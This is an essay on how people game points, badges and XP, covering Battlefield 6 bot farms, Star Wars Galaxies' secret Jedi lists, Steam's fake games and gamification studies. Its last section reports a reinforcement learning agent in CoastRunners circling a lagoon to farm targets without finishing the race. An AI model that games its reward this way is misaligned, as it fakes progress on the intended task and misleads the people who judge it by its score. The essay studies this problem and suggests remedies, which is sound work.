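Players soon found other places to farm. Gallant thought they wanted these places because missions gave little loot and often rewarded them with reputation with a faction, which was harder to get excited about than a glowing object on the ground. Bungie seems to have agreed, because it promised more loot for completing activities. In the slime and quest example, this amounts to raising the reward for the quest.

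### Collusion and the Battlefield 6 farms

In competitive games, players can also collude to farm points. Two opponents may take turns losing (win trading), or one may stand still while the other collects kills, a form of boosting. Both methods exploit rules that award points for beating an opponent on the assumption that the opponent is trying to win.

Battlefield 6, a military shooter that Electronic Arts (EA) released on 10 October 2025, let players do this without a human accomplice. In its Portal mode, they could design their own matches, host them on EA's servers and fill them with bots (computer-controlled soldiers). A host could set up bots that barely fought back and invite others to shoot them.

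In an interview published two weeks before launch, the designer Olivier Thivierge said the team worried that inventive matches would get lost among XP farms (Yang, 2025, *How Battlefield 6's Portal lets you build your own war*). The team therefore planned to sort matches into two groups. Those close to the standard game would award XP in the usual way. The freer ones would award about the same on average, but only for time played, so that there would be "no risk for exploits". In Team Fortress 2, players had already exploited a reward for time played.

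XP farms appeared on launch day. In most of them, players earned XP by killing bots rather than by idling. Either the rule at launch differed from the one Thivierge described, or farms could qualify as standard matches. A community manager later conceded that players were frustrated because what shipped differed from what they had expected, and that the messages about which matches earned progress had been unclear.

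Players used Reddit to share codes for joining XP farms, and video makers advertised the best ones, according to Wccftech's *Battlefield 6 Players Are Taking Advantage of XP Farms in Portal*. When EA closed a popular farm, somebody could open another. This is a loose form of collusion, in which a host supplies helpless opponents and strangers share the experience points.

XP farming in Battlefield 6 harmed other people more than felling forests did in Civilization 3, where farming alone mostly bores the player doing it. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 officially nerfs XP farming servers into the ground* reports that farms took up so much server space that for days nobody else could host a match. EA's community manager, EA_Leeuw, confirmed the problem in *Battlefield 6*, a notice of 17 October, writing that the servers had reached full capacity and that a large number existed mainly to earn XP,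 inflate statistics and win accolades by defeating bots. EA had the server data, so its notice is better evidence of scale than a reporter's look through the menus, though it gives no figure more precise than "a large number".

In the same notice, EA said it completely understood the motive. Players had complained that progress was too slow, and the company raised the XP for finishing a match by 10% and the daily bonus by 40%. It also cut the XP needed for the first 20 ranks of weapon attachments, so that players would unlock them almost twice as fast. Some of the game's challenges required feats that were hard to achieve in a normal match. Windows Central's *RIP BF6 Portal* describes an easy way to earn the last sniper rifle by lying down in a farm and shooting mindless bots in the head.

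As with Destiny, the farm was popular partly because players disliked the intended route. In Battlefield 6, however, the developer also had a financial interest in how quickly players progressed. PC Gamer points out that the game sold double-XP tokens and would soon sell a seasonal pass with rewards to unlock. If XP came too easily, players would have little reason to pay to skip ahead.

EA then removed nearly all the XP from many farms. Windows Central warned that hosts whose matches involved no farming might lose XP too. PC Gamer's reporter found that most of the servers he looked at still gave full XP. These included his own, which was mostly bots, and a few that openly advertised "GUNLESS BOTS, EASY XP". He guessed that the developers were flagging farms by hand. GamesRadar's *As Battlefield 6 cracks down on Portal bot farms with XP caps* lists further measures for a trial group of community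 servers, including a limit on XP per minute and checks for players who stood idle or ran in loops.

The developers acknowledged that some players considered the farms necessary. GamesRadar's *Battlefield 6 devs are waging war on XP farms* quotes replies that include a popular proposal to let Portal matches unlock weapons and complete challenges but add nothing to a player's account rank. Players with little free time, such as a 40-year-old with a wife and two children, could then get the equipment, and the rank would still mean something. The game had used XP both to grant power and to record accomplishment, and the proposal separates these uses.

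A year later, the same game had a dispute over an unannounced XP cap. When a new season began in October 2026, players noticed that the XP they received no longer matched their scores at the end of a match. Their tests revealed a cap of 300,000 XP on weapon progress, and anything they earned beyond it was lost. They first thought the cap applied only to Portal, but then found it in ordinary multiplayer too. The developers removed it within hours and said it was an unintended effect of a configuration change. Co (2026), in *Battlefield 6 XP Cap Removed by Devs*, suspected that the developers had hoped no one would notice, though he offered no proof and admitted that he isn't a developer.

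## Does it matter whether players know how the metric works?

Players can't farm an activity for points until they know it awards points. A designer who expects players to exploit any rule they know might try to hide the rule. The makers of Star Wars Galaxies, an online role-playing game that launched in June 2003, hid the requirements for what players wanted most, becoming a Jedi, and the secret lasted for several months.

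### The secret path to becoming a Jedi

The Jedi of the Star Wars films are warriors with almost magical powers. In *A Jedi Saga* (2015), Koster describes the problem they caused in the game he had led as creative director. Everyone wanted to be a Jedi, but the films set in the same period as the game contained hardly any, and a Jedi could beat anyone else. His team considered leaving Jedi to computer-controlled characters, making them no stronger than other characters, or moving the story to a later period. Koster also proposed a separate mode in which a Jedi who died was gone for good, but none of these ideas was adopted.

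Koster expected that if players could earn the powers through a quest or a points total, they would share the solution and the powers would go to whoever wanted them most. He wanted them to go to people who enjoyed the whole game. The team therefore planned a large pool of actions in four categories, one for each of Richard Bartle's player types. An action might be visiting the highest place on a planet, making a certain gesture, crafting a certain item or fighting five duels. Each player would get a different random list with some actions from every category. The game would not reveal the list or tell players when they had completed an entry. Players who finished the list would find out at their next login. Most of the developers didn't know how the system worked either.

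The team then ran out of time to write the code to track all these actions. The game already recorded which skills each character had learned, so a colleague asked whether the lists could consist of skills alone. The skills included fighting, surveying and entertaining, so they seemed to cover the same range of players. Koster had a dozen other things to do and agreed in a conversation of about a minute.

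For the first few months, the rule stayed secret. Some players believed that the staff were watching them and would pick the deserving, while others mistook unfinished parts of the game for the start of a Jedi quest. Koster remembers that people mostly played the professions they liked, such as dancer, doctor or weaponsmith. But nobody became a Jedi. The team estimated from the rate at which players were learning skills that the first would appear in about 2012. The marketing department at LucasArts, the Star Wars games company, wanted one by Christmas and told the team to drop hints.

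### What a few hints gave away

The hints came from holocrons, rare objects that each revealed one profession on the player's own list. Lists differed, so a hint didn't directly help anyone else. But when players compared their hints, they noticed that every one named a profession. Koster thinks the secret was out as soon as three people had compared hints.

A rough calculation supports him. If the lists had followed the original design and a quarter of their entries had been skills, three random hints would all have named skills in only 1 case out of 64, and ten hints in about one case in a million. A single player would need many holocrons to learn this much, but players on a busy forum could do it quickly.

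Players call this kind of work *theorycraft*: reconstructing a game's hidden formulas through tests and calculation, usually as a group. The discovery of Battlefield 6's XP cap was another example. Some Galaxies players created batches of identical characters and gave each one a holocron before it had done anything else, to see whether a character's starting choices determined its list. They thought they had found a pattern, but others replied that it didn't hold for everybody. The answer hardly mattered, because players already knew that the lists contained professions and could make progress by learning every profession in alphabetical order, which they did.

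A list of 4 professions out of 32 could be any of 35,960 combinations, but players didn't have to guess the right one. Learning an unnecessary profession only took extra time, and anyone who learned all 32 was certain to have covered the list.

Most would finish a little sooner. The 4 required professions divide the other 28 into five groups: those before the first required one, those between consecutive required ones, and those after the last. In a random order, each group contains 28/5 = 5.6 professions on average. The player can skip only the final group, and so learns 32 − 5.6 = 26.4 professions on average. Hints that named all four would cut this to 4.

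SiliconANGLE's *How the desire for Jedi killed Star Wars Galaxies* (2015) gives the requirement for becoming a Jedi as mastering four professions, but this is probably slightly wrong, since players at the time counted five. Chariyc, who wrote the guide *So, you want to be a Jedi?* after mastering 11 professions without becoming one, described the theory at the time that holocrons named four professions and the fifth could be any of the remaining 28. According to a reply in the forum thread *Free Jedi Skill XP unlocks Query*, the developers raised the number from five to eight when too many players were succeeding, but holocrons still gave only four hints.

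| Professions required (of 32) | Average learned without hints | Average learned with four hints |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 29.3 | 27.2 |

These averages don't account for some professions taking longer than others or having to come first, but they show how much of the damage came from knowing the form of the rule. Even a player with no holocron could now plan a route to becoming a Jedi that was long but certain to end. The table also suggests that raising the requirement to eight cancelled nearly all the help from the hints. It would have kept Jedi rarer, but only by making each player who wanted to become one complete almost nine more professions.

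### Did the hints ruin the game?

Before the game opened, Koster had told its future players on a forum that they would do something less fun if they saw "a carrot at the end of the stick", and he now watched it happen. Dancers who had enjoyed joking with an audience tramped through mud in search of minerals. Doctors learned to use machine guns, and explorers got stuck in medical centres treating queues of fighters. Some found they liked their new work, but most hurried through it or automated it with macros (scripts that repeat a player's commands).

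TechRadar's *How Star Wars*, a history of the game, describes the effect on the player-run economy. Armour-makers abandoned their shops to retrain as dancers, and almost nothing kept its value except holocrons and equipment for levelling quickly. A few objectors kept their own trades and made money from everyone else's rush.

Koster says subscriber numbers had risen every month until then and began to fall one month after the holocrons appeared. He traces every later overhaul of the game to that decline. He warns that his memory may be wrong on many details, because he was writing fifteen years after the story began and a dozen after it ended. He gives no subscription figures, and by that time he was already moving to another job.

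There are other possible causes. At launch, players could not log in, combat was badly unbalanced, and much of the planned content was missing. Koster himself says the game had already lost a huge number of subscribers because of these problems. A game can grow while players leave if enough new ones arrive, then shrink when fewer do. Galaxies might have reached that point around Christmas even without holocrons. The later redesigns and competition from World of Warcraft that TechRadar also blames cannot explain the first fall, because that rival online game opened only in November 2004 and the major redesigns came after it.

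Readers who commented on Koster's account support at least part of his explanation. One had spent about two months becoming a master weaponsmith, then followed hints from holocrons to become a dancer, a musician and finally a bounty hunter. He used macros for dancing and music, gave up his weapons trade to hunt bounties, and quit the game before mastering it because he no longer felt attached to his character. Another left a month or two after the hints arrived, after realising how much grinding they required. A third ignored the hints and had a wonderful year selling modified blasters. People who comment on a designer's blog a decade later are hardly typical players. Their stories make it likely that hints changed how people played and drove some away, but we can't tell from them whether that was enough to turn growth into decline.

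The team eventually replaced the secret lists with a series of quests, and Jedi became common. A later overhaul let players choose Jedi as a starting profession.

### Why an uncertain reward can help

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea of hiding a test's content to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Two researchers made a similar case in 2004 for English hospitals, which had learned to game a published list of performance indicators. American law schools have also gamed a magazine's published ranking formula, for example by creating make-work jobs for their graduates to raise their employment figures.

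Ederer and colleagues used a mathematical model to study when the benefits of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which task is easier for them. The employer wants a fair amount of effort on both.

Suppose a player has 10 hours in a game and can earn 10 points per hour by fighting or 8 by crafting, while the designer wants players to do some of each. If all the points count, the player fights for 10 hours and gets 100. Now suppose the designer announces that a coin toss at the end will decide whether only the fighting points or only the crafting points count.

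| Hours fighting | Hours crafting | Points if fighting counts | Points if crafting counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 4.4 | 5.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

A player who cares only about the average will still fight for all 10 hours. A player who dislikes risk may prefer an even split, which gives up 5 points on average but removes the risk of ending with nothing. The coin toss therefore encourages balance only in players who want to avoid that risk.

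In the full model, the worker also decides how hard to work. Let λ (lambda) be the cost of effort on the harder task compared with the easier one, β (beta) the pay for each unit of performance on the task that counts, and r the strength of the worker's dislike of risk. If only one task ends up counting, and the worker does some of each, then the difference between the two efforts is

ln λ / (rβ).

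The gap shrinks when the stakes are higher or the worker is more cautious. With λ = 1.25, as in the example, and β = 9, a worker whose r is 0.1 puts 1.92 units of effort into the easier task and 1.67 into the harder one. At r = 0.01, the efforts are 3.16 and 0.68. When r is below about 0.006, the worker puts no effort into the harder task. Employers can also use a milder lottery, in which both tasks count but chance decides which one counts more.

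Ederer and colleagues prove that such a lottery can beat every simple, open pay scheme in certain conditions, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately. But cautious workers want higher pay in return for uncertainty, and this often costs the employer more than balance between the tasks is worth. An open scheme does better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not cautious enough, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference between the tasks.

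They also compare only schemes that pay a fixed rate for each unit of measured performance. They note that a more complicated open formula could match the lottery at lower cost, though people might struggle to understand it. In the game example, a fairly simple formula would work. If the designer announced that only the lower of the two totals would count, the player would split the time 4.4 to 5.6 without a coin toss.

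As Bentham predicted, the hidden lists in Galaxies led ambitious players to go through the whole syllabus. But the game depended on people specialising in work they enjoyed and trading with one another. Koster wanted a few unusually versatile players to become Jedi, but he never wanted every dancer to learn surveying. His situation resembles the case in the model where the worker's preferences outweigh the employer's need for balance.

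A lottery can also last longer than a secret. Everybody in the model knows both pay formulas and the odds, but nobody can know the result of a coin toss before it happens. The Galaxies lists already existed, so every hint that players shared made them permanently easier to work out.

### Secrecy, chance, variety and hindsight

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) reviews several ways to make a measure harder to game. He draws on examples from schools, business and public policy, and offers these methods as design advice that he has not tested in experiments.

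Keeping a metric secret works best when people know the goal but not the measure. A student who knows an exam's subject can prepare without seeing the questions, but one who doesn't know the subject has no reason to study anything in particular. Star Wars Galaxies players were roughly like the second student, since nobody had told them what sort of play would make them Jedi. Their theories about which players deserved it gave them little to act on.

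A metric also becomes harder to keep secret over time. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that people can infer what an evaluator is measuring once they see who gets rewarded. Galaxies would probably have had this problem even without holocrons, because the first few Jedi could have compared everything they had done. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy suits measures that an evaluator uses once and then replaces, as schools do when they write new exam questions each year. Even new exams favour students who know what kinds of questions usually come up. Trainers who hide tests from language models also have trouble keeping the measure secret if a model can learn how its grader works.

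Randomisation, as in the coin toss, makes gaming the metric less rewarding because nobody knows which trick will work. It also weakens the incentive for honest effort. Random weights will usually match the designer's goal less closely than carefully chosen ones, and people may resent a reward that depends on luck.

Diversification means using several measures that reward different behaviour. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science and art lessons, and adding even a rough measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. The benefit disappears when one trick works on every measure, as when pupils cheat on all their tests. The original Jedi design included travel, duels and social gestures as well as skills. Players might still have listed every possible action and worked through the list, but they would have needed many different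 methods. The simpler version required only skills, many of which players could learn using macros.

An evaluator can also choose the measure after people have acted, or announce several measures and later drop any that people have gamed. Valve did something similar in Team Fortress 2 when it deleted items that players had earned with idling programs. Manheim warns that evaluators can use this freedom to justify decisions they have already made, or to favour their friends. He suggests explaining the procedure in advance and letting an outsider choose. Even then, feedback arrives late, and people learn less from it.

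Honest participants bear much of the burden of these methods. They get less guidance about what to do, they can't easily check whether the evaluator treated them fairly, and they have to trust whoever knows the rule. This is especially awkward for a game, because players like levels partly for the clear, regular feedback they give. A player who kills a monster and sees no number go up may think the game is broken.

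Manheim's other suggestions don't require hiding the measure. Designers can try to game a measure before they introduce it, and check regularly whether behaviour has changed. They can add human judgement, although people may then flatter the judges. They can also reward anyone who reaches a fixed standard and give nothing extra for exceeding it, which removes the reason to push a number as high as possible. However, a limit can become a target. He cites a rule on the maximum working hours of flight crews, after which airlines tried to schedule their staff as close to the maximum as they could. He recommends abandoning a measure when it does more harm than good.

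### Steam's trading cards

Valve used a mixture of these methods on Steam, its online shop for PC games. Since 2013, people who play certain games there have received digital trading cards, which they can collect, swap or sell. As in Team Fortress 2, the reward depended on time spent playing.

This time some of the farmers were game developers. GameSpot's *Valve Is Changing Steam Trading Cards To Combat "Fake Games," Here's How* quotes Valve's explanation from May 2017. A developer would release a worthless game and generate thousands of free access codes for it. Bots then used the codes to run the game and collect cards, which the developer sold. The bots' activity also made the fake games look popular, which misled the software that recommends games to Steam's customers.

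Valve decided that a game would not give out cards until it reached a "confidence metric", a score meant to show that real people were buying and playing it. Valve said the score combined various pieces of data but did not say which. Once a game qualified, everyone who had already played it would get the cards they had missed, so honest players would lose nothing by starting early.

Valve relied on the variety of its data as well as on secrecy. Its system for admitting new games to the shop had used only votes and comments from a small share of Steam's users, which cheats could easily produce. Ordinary customers interact with a game in many more ways, and Valve expected faking all of them to be harder. It had considered restricting the access codes, but honest developers needed them, and cheats could have found another way to supply their bots. Valve wanted a fake game to cost more than its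 cards would earn.

Forbes-Calvin reports in *Valve taking further steps to address "fake games"* that by 2018 the makers of fake games had moved from cards to offering players huge numbers of achievements and extra titles to display on their profiles. Valve extended the same confidence metric to these features. A game that had not yet qualified could offer no more than 100 achievements, and they would not count towards a player's total. Valve said that an insignificant number of users had been taking advantage. The move to achievements suggests that the first change had made cards less profitable, but Valve published no figures to confirm this.

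Some customers worried about fairness from the start. PC Gamer's *Steam trading cards are getting an update to prevent abuse* mentions a commenter who feared that small but genuine games would fall short of the hidden threshold. Valve replied in general terms that the change would affect only a limited number of games. Years later the restriction still annoyed people who collect achievements, and one of them wrote a complaint for the website GameGrin titled *Dear Steam Profile Features Limited, I Hate You*.

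Valve has since explained part of the rule in *Profile Features*, its guide for developers, which says the metric uses sales and player engagement but not reviews, wishlists or total playtime. Excluding total playtime makes sense because bots can run a game all day. The guide gives no thresholds, but Steam checks each game several times a day, so developers can see roughly when theirs qualifies. They could then compare sales figures to narrow down the threshold, much as Galaxies players worked out the form of their lists.

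Knowing the threshold would probably help a cheat less than it helped the Galaxies players. A cheat with a fake game would have to produce convincing sales and a broad base of players, and both cost money. An honest developer hardly needs to know the number, because the obvious way to reach it is to make a game that people want to buy and play. Galaxies players had no such option, since their lists might require a profession they hated.

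## What do controlled and natural experiments with points and badges show?

Johnson and Koster mostly remember the players who caused trouble. Experiments also include the people who ignored the points, and some show how people behave without points. Much of this evidence comes from outside games, where companies and researchers have added points, levels, badges and leaderboards to ordinary tasks, a practice known as *gamification*.

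### Points for describing paintings

In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* (2017), Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues asked 273 people to describe the mood of 15 abstract paintings. Each painting appeared for five seconds, and participants then typed as many tags (short descriptive labels) as they liked.

The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group saw only the paintings, and another earned 100 points for every tag. A third group also had a progress bar towards the next level. The fourth had a leaderboard with four invented rivals. The rivals' scores matched the level thresholds (1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points), so the third and fourth groups had the same targets. Participants couldn't exchange their points for anything, and everyone entered the same raffle for gift coupons.

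Two judges then rated how well each tag fitted its painting. The paper gives separate results for two personality types, which this table combines:

| Group | People | Tags per person | Tag quality (1–3) | Interest in the task (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 68 | 54.3 | 1.44 | 4.83 |
| Points | 75 | 64.4 | 1.39 | 4.53 |
| Points and levels | 65 | 73.1 | 1.44 | 4.84 |
| Points and leaderboard | 65 | 75.6 | 1.42 | 4.76 |

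Points alone raised the number of tags by about 19%, and the leaderboard raised it by 39%. Points had an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, and the leaderboard and levels added a further 0.39 and 0.35. The differences in quality and interest were small enough to be due to chance.

This is milder than farming. Participants could have typed any words they liked for 100 points each, but on average they wrote more tags of about the same quality. Quality may still have slipped a little, because across the whole study, people who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones (a correlation of −0.38). If the extra tags followed this pattern, 20 more would lower a person's average quality by only about 0.06 points, and a comparison between groups of this size would often miss such a small drop.

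Gamification Research's *Gamification Absolved?* (2014) reports that an earlier experiment by Mekler's team even found an improvement on a cruder measure. The share of nonsensical tags, such as "the", was lower with game elements. The 2017 study removed such tags before the judges saw them, so its quality scores could not show this kind of change.

The 2017 study took about 22 minutes per person, which gave participants little time to get bored or look for exploits. Mekler and colleagues also point out that the platform rewarded only the number of tags and never told people whether a tag was good.

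### Racing towards a badge

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives users badges for reaching certain totals. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) studied two of these badges using a record of every action on the site from July 2008 to December 2010. The Civic Duty badge required 300 votes on questions or answers. The Electorate badge required 600 votes on questions, and at least one question vote for every four answer votes. Users could see how many votes they still needed.

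The researchers counted each winner's days from the day they received the badge (day 0). They kept only people who had been active at least 60 days before and after it. Voting rose as day 0 approached, then fell almost immediately to near its usual level. Before the Electorate badge, people also voted less on answers, which did not count towards the 600. They asked and answered questions about as often as before, so most of the extra votes added to their total activity on the site.

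Anderson and colleagues also report that users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the Electorate badge than after. They give no figure and did not test the cause. Users hurrying to earn the badge may have judged the questions less carefully.

They explain this with a mathematical model in which each person has a preferred mix of activities, including time away from the site. Departing from this mix makes the person less satisfied, and holding a badge makes them more satisfied. After every action, there is a small chance that the person leaves for good, which works like the discount factor in the slime example. A distant badge is therefore worth little, and people work harder as it gets closer. Once they have it, they have no reason to keep up the extra work.

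This makes a badge more like a one-time quest than a slime that keeps reappearing. The model also suggests that badges should be surprisingly hard to get. In one simulation, a simulated user who would normally take the rewarded action 5 times before leaving took it most often when the badge required 75.

### The phantom peak

Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* that lining up users' histories by the day they earned a badge can create a peak in activity on that day even if nobody cares about the badge. Suppose that a user who has never heard of the badge tosses a coin every morning and casts 10 votes if it lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 5 votes a day. The user's total can reach the 600 votes needed for the badge only on a day when the user votes, so the record will always show 10 votes on the day of the award,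 twice the average.

In general, a busy day is more likely than a quiet one to carry someone past the threshold. If daily counts are independent and the threshold is large, the expected number of actions on day 0 is

mean + variance / mean.

For the coin-tossing user, this is 5 + 25/5 = 10. A user who casts exactly 5 votes every day has zero variance and shows no peak.

The same problem affects *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020), which found a similar rise and fall in editing on Stack Overflow and two related sites, again by centring the data on the day of the badge. But the formula adds votes only on day 0, so it can't explain a rise over many days unless busy days also tend to cluster. It also doesn't explain why people voted less on answers. Part of the pattern Anderson and colleagues found is therefore probably real.

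To find out whose behaviour had changed, Hoernle and colleagues studied 6,916 people who won the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. They applied a statistical model to each person's votes in the five weeks before and the five weeks after the award to estimate the person's usual voting rate and how far they departed from it.

| Response to the badge | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
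| Strong | 1,447 | 20.9% |
| In between | 2,579 | 37.3% |
| None | 2,890 | 41.8% |

At their peak, people who responded strongly cast roughly 15 extra votes a day, and afterwards they nearly stopped voting. Some of those votes may just have come earlier, so the badge may have added fewer votes overall than the peak suggests. The model assumes that everyone's response follows the same pattern and differs only in strength, and the researchers concede that this describes the middle group poorly.

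They also surveyed 70 Stack Overflow users, of whom 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part. Half said they wanted to raise their reputation score, a separate points total that voting does not increase. A user who ignores a voting badge may therefore still be trying to earn reputation points.

The badge winners were 0.18% of the people who voted on the site, but they cast 38.4% of the votes. The study leaves out people who worked towards the badge and gave up, so it can't show how common a strong response is among all users.

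### What happened when GitHub removed its streaks

Removing a counter is a better test. On 19 May 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, stopped showing users' current and longest *streaks* on their profiles, without warning. A streak is the number of days in a row with at least one contribution. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the behaviour of 433,138 developers before and after the change. In this natural experiment, nobody chose at random who would lose the counters, but developers could not prepare for the change, so a sudden shift in behaviour on that date is probably a response to it.

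| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of days with just one contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

The first row compares streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those from the same weeks of 2017. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after it.

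After GitHub removed its streak counters, very long streaks became less than half as common. Days with a single contribution, the minimum needed to continue a streak, also became rarer. They were most common near the end of long streaks. But even without the counters, almost a third of the days in long streaks had just one contribution. GitHub had kept a coloured calendar of each user's activity, so developers still had some reason to avoid gaps.

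The evidence on weekends is weaker. The yearly figures hardly moved. A statistical model of the weeks around the change estimated larger drops, but the estimate fell from 9.9 percentage points when comparing one week on either side to 2.4 when comparing three. The model also estimated drops of a similar size around some dates in September and October, when GitHub had not removed anything.

Moldon and colleagues argue that developers had also copied their friends' streaks. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had kept a streak of at least 8 days were connected to someone else who had done so, compared with 26.5% a year later. However, the later figure counted only streaks from the previous 12 months, so there were fewer such people to be connected to. A measure of clustering that accounts for this fell for streaks of at least 15 and 32 days, but not for streaks of at least 8 days.

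More than 1,600 of the developers had joined public challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many abandoned their streaks as soon as GitHub removed the counters. Others continued to 100 days and stopped before they reached 105, so the target still mattered to people who had made it their own goal.

The researchers did not measure code quality. They doubt that people who logged in to make a single contribution did much useful work, but one contribution can also contain a full day's programming. The study is strong evidence that the counters changed when and how regularly people worked, but it does not show whether the software got worse.

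### Pupils who game tutoring software

Ryan Baker's research on tutoring software measures the true objective, learning. The software sets a problem, gives hints on request and lets the student move on after a correct answer. Some students ask for hints until the software gives them the answer. Others type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts one. Researchers call this "gaming the system". *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* estimates that 10–40% of students do it at least some of the time.

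Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, observed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 learning to draw scatterplots with tutoring software. Observers watched each pupil an average of eight times over two lessons, for 20 seconds each time, while pretending to look at someone else. The pupils took a test before and after using the software. Baker later wrote in *Gaming the System* that the original aim was to study off-task behaviour in general, such as chatting.

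Chatting took up 11% of the observed time and gaming only 3%, but gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a clear link to lower scores on the final test. Its correlation with those scores was −0.38, or −0.34 after the researchers allowed for pupils' earlier knowledge and general achievement. The correlation for chatting was −0.19, which could be due to chance.

| Group | Pupils | Test before | Test after |
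|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, similarly low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |

Pupils who frequently gamed the system had known much less at the start, so the fairest comparison is with the 24 others who also started with low scores. Those pupils scored 24 percentage points higher on the final test. With only eight pupils in the gaming group, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Observers also watched each pupil for less than three minutes in total, so a pupil could be placed in that group after being seen gaming only once or twice.

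The study can't show that gaming caused the poor results, because a pupil who is stuck may both game the software and learn little. A later experiment by Baker, described in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. In 2006 he gave some pupils an animated dog that looked pleased when they made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. The software also returned them to the material they had gamed. These pupils gamed less and scored higher on the final test than a control group, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra work on that material rather than from the dog.

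Vanacore and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in ten American schools, in which pupils spent nine half-hour sessions on one of four algebra programs. Two programs were games, and two set ordinary problems. Of the latter, one gave hints and feedback immediately, and the other only at the end of each problem set. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate which pupils tended to game the software.

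One of the algebra games helped pupils whether or not they tended to game the system, while the other harmed those who did. Withholding hints may have helped pupils who gamed the system, but an earlier analysis of the same trial found that those with little tendency to do so learned more with immediate hints. This remedy, like Manheim's methods for protecting a metric, made things harder for honest users.

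### XP in language-learning apps

The language-learning app Duolingo uses XP much as a video game does. Deconstructor of Fun's *Leagues*, a commentary on the app's design, explains that Duolingo puts users into random groups of 30 and ranks them by the XP they earn in a week. A learner who wants to win has a reason to choose the lessons that give XP fastest, and doing so raises the score the other 29 need to win.

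A writer for Android Authority admits to rushing through lessons during temporary XP boosts to climb the leaderboard, instead of taking time to learn. This is one person's experience. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2022) is a qualitative study of learners who misuse the app's game features. Such studies are better for learning why people do this than for measuring how many do.

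*LINK* (2026), a catalogue of designs for educational software, warns that leaderboards may discourage lower-ranked learners or shift attention from understanding to collecting points. In *Gamification with Purpose* (2025), a survey of what learners prefer, people who considered themselves competitive chose leaderboards as a source of motivation, but one survey participant said they could also be demotivating. Neither shows how much leaderboards change what people learn. *Understanding the role of competition beliefs and learning* (2026) notes that little is known about how learners' beliefs about competition affect their engagement with apps like Duolingo.

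*Gamification Box* (2026) calls the evidence on performance mixed, and cites a 2023 study that found no significant benefit from common features such as points, levels and scoreboards. It contrasts this with strong evidence that people remember more when they spread their study over time. A streak could therefore help language learners by bringing them back on different days, even if it led to many very short lessons. Coming back every day has no such obvious benefit for a programmer on GitHub.

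### Which of the designers' claims hold up?

People changed their behavior when Mekler's experiment added targets and when GitHub removed one, which supports Koster's claim that a visible target changes what people do. Neither result proves that holocrons caused Star Wars Galaxies to lose subscribers, but both make Koster's account of dancers trudging after minerals easier to believe.

Some people ignore a profitable trick, contrary to Johnson's claim that players can't. Two fifths of the Stack Overflow users who won the Electorate badge voted at their usual rate until they earned it, and about three quarters of the pupils Baker studied were never seen gaming the system. But Stack Overflow users lose very little by missing a badge, so players of competitive games may respond more strongly.

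More activity doesn't reliably improve results, but it doesn't always worsen them. In Mekler's experiment, people earned points for doing what the researchers wanted, and most seem to have done it in good faith. The pupils in Baker's study could get correct answers without learning, and those who often did so appear to have learned less.

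## What do learning agents do when a game's own points are their reward?

A game's score is a convenient reward for a learning agent because the game's makers have already defined it and a program can read it at every step. Dharna and colleagues call this the standard way to train agents on old Atari games. Where a game had no suitable score, researchers wrote their own rewards for things that usually go with progress, such as damaging enemies or collecting tools.

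The best-known failures date from 2016 to 2023, and each agent learned a single game, so we can infer little from them about current AI systems. The cases are also hand-picked. Dharna and colleagues called for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so an agent that learned to play as intended would rarely have qualified.

### The boat that circled a lagoon

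CoastRunners is a boat racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they assumed a high score would reflect good racing, so they included the game in an internal set of tests for racing agents.

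The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Clark and Amodei don't say whether those players were trying for points or for first place, so the figure is a poor measure of skill. Nobody could have spotted the problem from the score alone, only by watching the boat.

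OpenAI suggested several remedies but reported no test of them on this agent. The agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the course. People could rate its attempts, and a few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. Or it could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei warned that this last method could mislead an agent. If driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent may treat it as harmless in a setting where it is dangerous.

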